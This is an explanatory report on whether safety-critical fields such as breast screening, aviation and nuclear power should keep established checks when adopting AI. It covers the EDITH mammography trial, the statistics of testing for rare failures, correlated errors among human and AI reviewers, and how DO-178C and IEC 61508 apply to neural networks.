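# Whether to keep established quality-control processes when adopting AI in safety-critical fields

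## The checks in question and what keeping them could mean

A field is safety-critical when a failure in it can kill or injure people, as in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Over decades, these fields have developed quality-control processes to find errors before they reach a passenger or a patient. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make these processes harder to carry out or justify. Some depend on engineers understanding how a product works, which is hard when software has learned its behaviour from data. Others take years, or consist of work that AI might do itself, such as looking at an X-ray a second time.

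In British breast screening, two specialists, usually radiologists, read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), a practice called double reading. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, states that about 2.1 million women are screened a year and that fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer. Second readers therefore spend nearly all their time confirming that there is nothing to find. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that the country is short of almost 2,000 clinical radiologists, a gap of 29% that may reach 39% by 2029.

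In November 2026 the University of Cambridge announced the start of EDITH, a £10 million trial of whether software can take over some of that reading. According to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 30 centres will enrol 660,000 women, and the trial will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three pathways. On ordinary days two experts read each mammogram. On second-reader days one expert reads it, and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed. On triage days the AI first labels the likelihood of cancer as low or high, then one expert reads the low-likelihood images and two read the rest, all of them able to see the AI's label. If the readings disagree about calling a woman back for tests, a further expert or a panel decides, even when the software caused the disagreement. Zhang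 reports that the National Health Service (NHS) will change its routine only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as present practice.

If it does, whether the NHS has kept double reading depends on how one defines the check: a second radiologist, a second look by any competent reader, or a low rate of missed cancers by whatever means. The same ambiguity affects aircraft certification, drug trials and the engineer's signature on a bridge design. Which of these checks should people keep, change or replace, and on what evidence?

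### What each check should catch

Engineers have the most explicit account of their checks. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have both worked for decades on the safety of critical software, give a simplified list of eight steps for systems such as flight control. Each step has a rough counterpart in breast screening, which appears in EDITH's registration and the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), although the trial's designers do not use these headings.

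| Step | For an autopilot | Nearest relative in EDITH |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | A description of the aircraft, the weather, the crew, the sensors and how they fail | The women invited, the X-ray machines, the readers, and the images AI cannot read, for instance because of breast implants |
| 2. System requirements | What the autopilot must do, such as hold altitude within a set range | Find cancers and recall few healthy women |
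| 3. Hazard analysis | A search for dangerous circumstances, such as the nose pitching down without a command | A list of possible harms: missed cancers, needless recalls, anxiety, extra radiation |
| 4. Safety requirements | Limits on failure, such as a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe | At least one human reads every image; no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women |
| 5. Requirements validation | A check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | Consultation with patient representatives over the recall limit; follow-up to see whether "cancers found" was the right thing to count |
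| 6. System specification | How the autopilot is to work | The reading pathway: who reads when, and which AI scores send an image to arbitration |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Code reviews, automated analysis of the code, tests | A set-up period in which two experts read as usual with the AI running alongside; a comparison of AI tools on stored images |
| 8. Assurance case | The argument for putting the aircraft into service | The results that go to the government and screening services, which decide on adoption |

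Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm in its setting, and it should catch dangers nobody had thought of. The setting matters because an autopilot on a test bench harms no one. In requirements validation, engineers then work out whether the written requirements would remove or reduce each hazard. These steps tend to repeat because a fix can create new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers add a fire suppression system to deal with a possible fire in the electronics bay, then have to consider what happens when that system fails.

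Verification and validation catch different errors. Verification shows that a product meets its specification, while validation shows that the product, or the specification itself, is right for its intended use. A product can pass verification and fail validation, which is roughly how Bloomfield and Rushby classify the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Similarly, the UK National Screening Committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) raises the possibility that software built to find more cancers may do so and still leave women worse off, if the extra cancers would never have caused harm and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment and anxiety.

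EDITH's investigators would count one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and would tolerate up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Across 2.1 million women a year, that comes to about 2,100 more cancers found and as many as 4,200 more women called back. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of those 2,100 cancers were dangerous, which the detection rate doesn't show. Interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, are a better guide because there should be fewer of them if the AI catches dangerous tumours early. The investigators will also count these over three years, so the count cannot be complete before late 2031, even if enrolment closes on schedule in November 2028.

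Independent review should catch the errors that a product's makers cannot see because they share the assumptions behind them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study of how to engineer such systems, recommends a separate team for verification and validation, with test data that it specifies and collects itself. The value of a second check depends on its independence, meaning the degree to which the two checks fail on different cases. Suppose each of two readers misses one cancer in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one cancer in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same faint tumours, one in ten still gets past, and the second reader adds cost without catching any more cancers. Real pairs fall in between. Imperial College London notes that in British practice the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision.

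On EDITH's triage days, when a lone expert reads an image labelled "low likelihood", that expert is the only safeguard against a wrong label. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should reject it, could weaken that safeguard. On second-reader days the expert commits to a reading before the AI produces one, so the AI's output can't influence it, though an expert who knows that software will follow may look less carefully.

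Certification is a formal decision by an authority that people may use a product for a stated purpose. It should prevent that decision from resting on the maker's own optimism. The stated purpose is essential. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The counterpart for many medical products is premarket review, in which a regulator assesses a product before it may go on sale. Authorities often ask for process evidence, such as review records, test plans and the testers' qualifications, which documents how people made and checked a product rather than its measured performance. A developer may combine all of this in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

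Change control should catch modifications that look harmless but undo an earlier safety argument. It relies on traceability, which means documented links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that meet it. An engineer who alters one function can use those links to find which tests to repeat. Screening programmes have a slower version of change control. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021, since withdrawn) explained that the UK National Screening Committee makes recommendations on major modifications. AI complicates this check. If a developer updates its product halfway through the EDITH trial, someone will have to work out whether the trial's results apply to the new version.

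Medicine relies more on clinical trials than aviation does on any comparable test. An engineer can usually reason from how a machine works to how it will behave. Nobody can do that reliably with a human body, so doctors compare groups of patients, which should reveal when a treatment that ought to work doesn't. Learned software is arguably more like the body than like an autopilot in this respect, since Bloomfield and Rushby concede that engineers can seldom say how it works in every circumstance.

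Professional sign-off makes a named person responsible for a decision, as when a licensed engineer seals a drawing or a radiologist signs a report. It should catch carelessness, but it works only if the signer has the time and knowledge to refuse. Postmarket monitoring means collecting data on a product's performance and failures after it is in use. It should catch problems the other checks missed, such as rare faults, errors on unfamiliar patients and slow decline in performance. EDITH's investigators plan to develop a monitoring method for a national rollout as part of the trial.

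### Three roles for AI

Arguments about "using AI" in these fields often fail to distinguish three jobs it can do. AI can be a component inside the product, like the vision system that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. An ordinary component has a written specification of what it should do. For a learned component, the National Academies explain, the training examples are the specification, and no collection of examples covers every possible input, so verifiers have to fall back on testing.

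AI can also help a professional make the product, for instance by drafting flight-control code or a list of hazards for an engineer to correct. Every existing check still applies to the finished product, which may contain no AI, but those checks may no longer work. People designed code review around the mistakes human programmers make and how quickly they make them. An engineer who approves AI-drafted code may also understand it less well than one who wrote it by hand.

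Finally, AI can replace the check, as it does in EDITH on days when it serves as the second reader. The questions then are whether the software catches what the old check caught and whether its failures overlap with those of the remaining human.

The same software can add to existing checks or replace one of them. In *Expert comments*, collected by NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, one expert regarded mammogram software as an addition to standard care when it supports a reader, and as a possible replacement when it reads independently. *The future of AI in breast screening*, from the Irish health service (HSE), describes both arrangements in practice. In a Scottish evaluation, AI rechecked mammograms that radiologists had already passed as normal, while in Denmark it replaced one human reader. The Scottish arrangement risks extra recalls and work. The Danish one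 also removes a human check, so it needs stronger evidence, even if the software is identical.

### Three positions on what to keep

Some people would keep the checks as they are until someone shows that a replacement is at least as good. Aviation strongly supports this view. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the methods are "quite elementary", mostly code review, code analysis and testing. They trace the failures to requirements validation and the steps that feed it. Nobody can say exactly which parts of such a process make it effective, so removing any of them is risky.

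But that record comes from software that people wrote and understood. It does not show that the same steps would work as well on learned software, which Bloomfield and Rushby expect to be difficult to specify and verify. They also do not want to keep every process unchanged, and they favour more automation in building assurance cases. Keeping a check also takes staff time, which is a drawback when the people who perform it are in short supply. AI may not relieve such shortages quickly. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

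Others would keep the purpose of each check and change the method. The National Academies want to adapt the V-model to machine learning. In this standard model of safety engineering, a project moves down from requirements through design to implementation, then back up through verification and validation. Engineers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and gather enough data to reach the accuracy each scenario requires. A separate team would still do the checking. EDITH's second-reader pathway similarly keeps two readings of every image but changes the second reader.

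This compromise is attractive, but it requires someone to state what each check was for, and checks acquire uses that nobody wrote down. A second radiologist may also teach a junior colleague or notice that an X-ray machine has begun to produce poor images. Software that matches the radiologist's detection rate might do neither.

A more radical camp would rely more on measured performance and on monitoring after release. It argues that patients and passengers care about results, that process evidence is at best a stand-in for them, and that long reviews delay products that might save lives. There is also a technical argument for monitoring. Developers test whether a learned component can recognise unfamiliar inputs by showing it unusual cases they have held back. The National Academies point out that this works only if those cases resemble the unfamiliar inputs the component will meet in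 use, which nobody can check before deployment. If so, some monitoring after release is unavoidable, although the National Academies want it to add to the earlier checks, not replace them.

One objection is that monitoring finds a fault only after it has hurt someone, and testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering how much harm a bad decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. A screening programme could switch its AI off quickly, but a missed cancer may take up to three years to surface, so the decision to switch it off could come late.

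### Evidence that can bear on the choice

Which evidence can help depends largely on how often failures happen and how soon they show. Cancers and recalls are common enough for a randomised trial to compare reading pathways directly. No such trial is possible for a flight-control system that must fail less than once in a billion hours, so the choice has to rest on indirect evidence: investigations of accidents in which a check was missing or too narrow, the history of how regulators approved earlier technologies and what was lost by waiting, and technical work on whether a given step can apply to learned software.

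Experiments can measure how often the person responsible for catching an AI's mistakes does so under controlled conditions, and field studies can show whether this happens in everyday work. Records from clinics and roads cover more cases than most trials, but they often lack a fair comparison group, so a fall in injuries may be due as much to lower-risk patients or quieter roads as to the software.

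None of this evidence automatically carries over from one check to another. A trial in which AI matched a human second reader would be a good reason to reconsider the second reader, but it would have almost no bearing on whether to drop hazard analysis for a reactor.

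## What testing can show and why process evidence was added

The most direct way to find out whether a product is safe is to run it and count its failures. Aviation and nuclear engineers test extensively, but they also ask for process evidence, such as review records, because the failures they most want to prevent are too rare to measure by testing.

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that any failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely be "extremely improbable". Their guidance suggests a rate of about one per billion flight hours. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* where this figure may come from. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each plane has 10 critical systems and each system can fail catastrophically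 in 10 ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. To expect none of them in 10 million hours, engineers must limit each to a rate of about one per billion hours.

The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a system just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that system still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

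### How much testing the target would take

Suppose engineers test a system for n hours and it never fails. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of a clean run that long is e^(−λn). A high failure rate would make the clean run a remarkable piece of luck, so statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

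e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free hours is about 3/n. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. Testing a thousand units in parallel would still take about 340 years. If one unit failed during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

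Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA from a stricter target, one failure per billion flights of ten hours each. Seeing such a system fail once would take an average of 1.14 million years of testing on one unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

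They also looked for ways around the problem, such as testing faster than real time, which works if the system is idle most of the time. If it receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. But a flight-control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Computers have improved enormously since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more operation. But engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right, and a mistake in either could spoil all 3 billion hours.

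Testers could also repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program. Between the first repair and the sixth, the share of inputs on which it failed fell from 98% to under 0.1%. On that trend the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) The wait is so long because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

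Repairs can also introduce new faults, and testing alone could rule these out only through another long run without failures. Strictly speaking, testing would have to start over after every change to the software, which is difficult when the developer updates a product several times a year.

The rule of three puts a ceiling on the failure rate, but a passenger might prefer to know the chance that the system will survive its next thousand hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this with Bayes' theorem, which combines what an observer believed before a test with what the test showed. Take an observer who knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the theorem gives the observer's belief about λ the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that belief gives

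P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure and there is no other evidence, we can be only 50% confident that it will run for another t₀ hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours would justify 91% confidence in the next hundred, but only about 0.1% confidence in the next million.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that their assumption is unrealistic, since nobody starts out this ignorant. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand for 1,000 hours without failure to justify a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46%, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

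### Does process evidence fill the gap?

In aviation, process evidence comes largely from DO-178, a set of guidelines for airborne software first issued in 1982. DO-178 examined ways of estimating the probability of software errors, concluded that none deserved enough confidence, and listed good practice instead of setting a numerical limit. In the 1992 version, DO-178B, all 66 objectives apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic, while only 28 apply where the consequences would be minor. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this approach, arguing that regulators demanded a very low failure probability, knew that nobody could demonstrate it, and settled for "some other, insufficient method of certification".

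A development method's track record is unlikely to make up for the limits of testing. Suppose a way of developing software has produced n products and every one has met its target. If engineers knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product also meets its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. It takes 98 successes in a row to reach 99%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the projects are alike and that the earlier products are known to have succeeded, which may itself take decades of service to establish.

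When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Yet he concluded of the approach behind this record that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". No one had shown quantitatively how meeting the objectives led to this safety. Companies keep their development data private, so outsiders mostly learn about the process when something goes wrong.

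Rushby lists other factors that may deserve part of the credit. Investigators study every accident, designs change slowly, the few firms involved have long experience, and developers test whole aircraft extensively without claiming credit for it under DO-178B. If these factors matter as much as the guidelines do, a newcomer could meet all 66 objectives and still build something less safe. Rushby already worried about this happening when work was outsourced to firms without a safety tradition.

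He also shows that even one objective is hard to replace. For the most critical software, engineers must derive tests from the requirements and check that the tests exercise the branching conditions in the code. Besides making testing more thorough, this forces engineers to write detailed requirements, since vague ones would not yield enough tests, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. An AI tool that wrote its tests directly from the code could reach the same coverage without providing either of these additional benefits.

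In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success, and they complained that nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. This lack of evidence is a serious gap in the case for keeping every existing step. But it doesn't support relying on tests instead, because the arithmetic above applies whether or not the recommended practices work.

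### The chance that software has no faults

It is also puzzling why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. DO-178's objectives are about whether software is correct, while the billion-hour target is about how often something fails.

Rushby's answer, developed with Bev Littlewood from earlier work, is that the evidence supports a different claim: that the software may be perfect. Perfect here means that it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. The standard of comparison is what the requirements should have been, so code that faithfully implements a dangerous requirement is imperfect. For a system that acts on demand, such as a reactor shutdown system,

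P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor to 1, its worst case. They then ask for enough random testing to show that the second is below a threshold, typically one in 1,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is feasible. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on the evidence that it is perfect.

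Rushby tried to quantify this for aircraft. The known incidents suggested to him that recent software failed about once per 10 million hours, or more often. If the uncredited testing keeps the second factor below one in 1,000, the most demanding level of DO-178B may leave about a one-in-10,000 chance of imperfection. This is an informed guess, and it is much higher than the one in a billion that regulators might infer from the absence of crashes.

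Still, the approach can support a claim about any length of operation, which testing can't. If software has a 99.99% chance of being free of dangerous faults, it has at least a 99.99% chance of causing no failure, whether it runs for an hour or a century.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply the idea to a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. One is complicated and presumably has faults, but engineers can estimate its failure rate. The other is so simple, and they have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect. Suppose the first fails once in 10,000 demands and the second has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect second channel fails every time the first does, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Engineers can multiply the two probabilities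 because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, and a difficult input that defeats the first channel cannot introduce one.

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* addresses the problem that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are not independent. Someone who has misunderstood how the reactor behaves may have misjudged both. The 1% is also a judgement, and no one can measure it by running the system.

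The two-channel argument also requires a channel that people can analyse more or less completely, which rules out most learned software for that channel. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose treating AI components as untrusted black boxes and putting an external guard around them. A simple conventional guard fits the argument well. But they acknowledge that a task such as recognising objects on a road is difficult without AI, so the guard may have to be a second AI. The guard's value then depends on whether the two AIs fail on the same cases.

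### When two checks fail together

As with the two mammogram readers earlier, two design reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent. Now suppose a fifth of the faults are hard to spot and the rest are easy. The reviewers still work without any contact, and each still misses 10% of faults overall.

| Faults | Share of all faults | Each reviewer misses | Both miss | Contribution to the total |
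|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 40% × 40% = 16% | 3.2% |
| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 2.5% × 2.5% = 0.0625% | 0.05% |
| All | 100% | 10% | | 3.25% |

More than three times as many faults get past both reviewers as would if their misses were independent, even though neither reviewer has influenced the other. The share of faults that both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across faults, which here is 1% plus 2.25%. Adding a third, identical reviewer reduces the share missed to about 1.3%, compared with 0.1% if misses were independent. The third reviewer helps less because almost all the faults left by then are hard to find, and the same faults are hard for every reviewer.

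A different kind of reviewer can change this. Suppose the second reviewer is a machine that misses 20% of all faults, twice as many as the human. It misses only 10% of the faults the human finds hard, and 22.5% of the rest. Together, the human and the machine miss 1.25% of all faults. The machine is the better second reviewer even though it is less accurate on its own, so choosing a second reviewer by individual accuracy can lead to the wrong choice.

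The best-known evidence on how much real checks overlap comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

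Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far too often, with as many as eight failing on a single input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors, reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent.

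These programmers were students. Better ones might have made fewer mistakes, but not necessarily more independent ones. Experiments can refute independence when failures are common, but Butler and Finelli explain why they can't establish it for the most reliable software, where failures are very rare. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours, and two fail together once per 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then predict that the system was hundreds of times safer than it really was.

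### Shared errors between AI models

AI has made extra versions and extra reviewers very cheap, so the old question of whether they fail independently matters more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Using the same specification, 23 models generated 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected under independence.

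Writing the programs in different languages barely helped. Shape of Code counts the joint failures among the programs in each language separately and finds 424 to 426 for each, so nearly all of the 429 inputs must have caused programs in all three languages to fail. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. This suggests that improving the specification would help more than adding a fourth language.

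Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed in the test. But by the rule of three, even a million random inputs without a failure can show only that the failure rate is probably below about three per million.

A broader study had less encouraging results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code from twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The problems were short contest exercises, so these percentages may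 not hold for flight software, but the advantage of mixing models probably does.

Outside programming, agreement between models can be misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

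*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. A hospital or engineering firm that upgraded both its AI and its AI checker could therefore make each more accurate but lose some of the benefit of having two.

All of these studies compare AI with AI. An AI and a human checker might miss fewer or more of the same errors than two people would, and the accuracy of each alone isn't enough to tell which. Finding out requires giving the AI and the human the same cases and counting the errors that both miss.

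### Where measurement can replace process evidence

The theory predicts that whether to keep a check depends mainly on how often failures occur. Where failures are frequent enough to count, measured performance can replace much of the evidence about how the developer made the product. To show that a failure happens in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or somewhat more if a few occur. Breast screening handles that many women in an ordinary day. If the AI and a human reader together miss fewer dangerous cancers than two human readers do, the quality of the developer's paperwork is secondary.

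Testing is also easier when the present standard is modest. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued that surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk to patients, and that a trial of reasonable size could show it. By contrast, human drivers already go a very long way between fatal crashes, so testers need to run driverless cars for enormous distances before they can compare death rates.

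For failures as rare as the loss of an aircraft, measured performance cannot replace process evidence at all before the product enters service. The alternative is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms if they needed greater reliability. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands by running about 30,000 demands without a failure.

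Test results cover only the conditions tested and the kinds of failure that someone thought to count. Hazard analysis is therefore still needed, even where measured performance can replace much of the other process evidence.

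## How far existing technical standards fit machine-learned components

Engineers rely on process evidence for failures too rare to measure, and the standards that set out this evidence are based on the assumption that people designed the software. Nobody designs a neural network, the most common kind of learned software, in quite that sense. A network is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start more or less random, and a training program adjusts them until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the general layout, but no one writes the rule by which the network distinguishes a runway from a road.

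DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the aviation guidelines discussed earlier, is a good test case because it is detailed and both American and European regulators accept it. It has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where the consequences would be minor, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined the objectives for a network that is trained in advance and does not learn in flight. They concluded that developers could meet every objective that applies at level D. At higher levels, they found some objectives that no one can meet and others that are easy to meet but show very little.

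### Requirements and traceability

Under DO-178C, developers write requirements at two levels. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, such as finding a runway in a camera image from five kilometres away and locating its centreline to within ten metres. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them.

Developers can write a neural network's high-level requirements in ordinary language, then review them and test against them as usual. But a clearly worded requirement may leave out most of what is hard to specify. The National Academies point out that it is unclear how anyone would specify formally that an image contains a car. The same is true of a runway, so in practice the definition has to come from the training images.

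Dmitriev and colleagues propose using the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. This follows an existing practice in which engineers build a mathematical model of a function and derive the code from it. Programmers turn the network's arithmetic into code, and tests confirm that the code computes what the network specifies. These tests do not establish whether the network itself is adequate, and a reviewer cannot judge whether a million weights are accurate or consistent by inspecting them.

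Dmitriev and colleagues regard the traceability objectives as unachievable for a neural network. An engineer can point to the lines of ordinary software that carry out a requirement, but not to the weights that carry out "ignore the taxiways". Level D avoids this problem only because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there.

Another option is to treat the weights as configuration data, a DO-178C category for things like databases that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data, so the original problem would remain.

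### What full test coverage shows

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. If tests based on the requirements never reach some part of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. The strictest version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies at level A and requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

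Suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers after landing if the left main wheel (A) and the right main wheel (B) are both on the ground, or if the pilot pulls a lever (C). The decision "(A and B) or C" has eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A: left wheel down | B: right wheel down | C: lever pulled | Spoilers rise? | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
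| 1 | True | True | False | Yes | A starting point |
| 2 | False | True | False | No | Differs from test 1 only in A, so A matters |
| 3 | True | False | False | No | Differs from test 1 only in B, so B matters |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes | Differs from test 3 only in C, so C matters |

This rule generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n separate conditions, while trying every combination requires 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

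If a programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", the spoilers would rise in test 2 with one wheel still in the air, and the test would fail. The rule can miss errors, even in conventional code. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", the code would pass all four tests with full coverage, but the lever would do nothing whenever the left wheel was off the ground. Still, the tests do at least exercise the logic that determines how the software behaves.

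A network has hardly any such logic in its code. For each of its units, the program multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up and, in many common designs, replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The code that runs the network is a loop with one decision, which checks whether a total is negative. Processing a single image repeats the loop thousands of times, normally with both negative and positive totals, so one test runs every line and produces both outcomes. Since the decision has only one condition, the same test also satisfies the strictest coverage rule. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the network could no longer tell a runway from a lake, but coverage would probably still be 100%.

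Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks, which might, for example, count the units that a test activates. But if each of 1,000 units can be on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 302 digits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these patterns and would need a reason to think they had chosen the right ones. In 2022, Dmitriev and colleagues judged that new methods for coverage and traceability were often still at an early stage.

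### Change control

Change control fits machine-learned components better. Developers can label, archive and lock a set of images or a file of weights as they would source code, and Dmitriev and colleagues see no obstacle to this at any level. Doing so is also useful because an accident investigator needs to know exactly which network the aircraft was running.

Deciding what to retest after a change is harder because it depends on traceability. Suppose developers retrain the runway network to improve it in fog. Training may alter every weight, so the network may also behave differently on clear days, and no document can show which old results still hold. The safe course is to repeat all the tests. This may be affordable if the tests only run stored images through a computer, but much less so if they include flights.

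### A network that met the requirements

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer from three aerospace companies, describes a network for which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed on a way to show compliance. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built the network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The developers chose a level D function so that they and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed without putting anyone at much risk.

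Collins described the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, its training data and its test results. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger system. The case shows that certification under existing rules is possible, but the circumstances were favourable. Testers can presumably use the conventional algorithm to get a correct answer for any input they choose, whereas no known algorithm does this for camera images. The pilot can also ignore a bad recommendation.

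### Why IEC 61508 advised against AI

Outside aviation, many industries follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns at chemical plants. Its four safety integrity levels set how much a safety function must reduce risk, with level 4 requiring the most. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act…* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022), the standard does not recommend AI at level 2 or above. AI may make it harder to understand, predict and test the software, and to show that it meets its specification and has no design faults.

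Most of these reasons match the problems with DO-178C, but the one about predictability needs qualifying. A frozen network running on suitable hardware can give the same output for the same input every time, according to a glossary of certification terms in The Air Current, an aviation publication. Engineers still have trouble predicting its output for inputs they have not tried.

Sovrano and Masetti conclude that IEC 61508 in practice forbids AI in much critical infrastructure. They may be reading it too broadly, since the entry they cite seems to concern AI used to correct faults. They also say that DO-178C bans AI at high assurance levels. The analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues suggests instead that developers cannot produce some of the evidence the standard requires. A committee could vote to lift a ban, but it would still need a substitute for the missing evidence.

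### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

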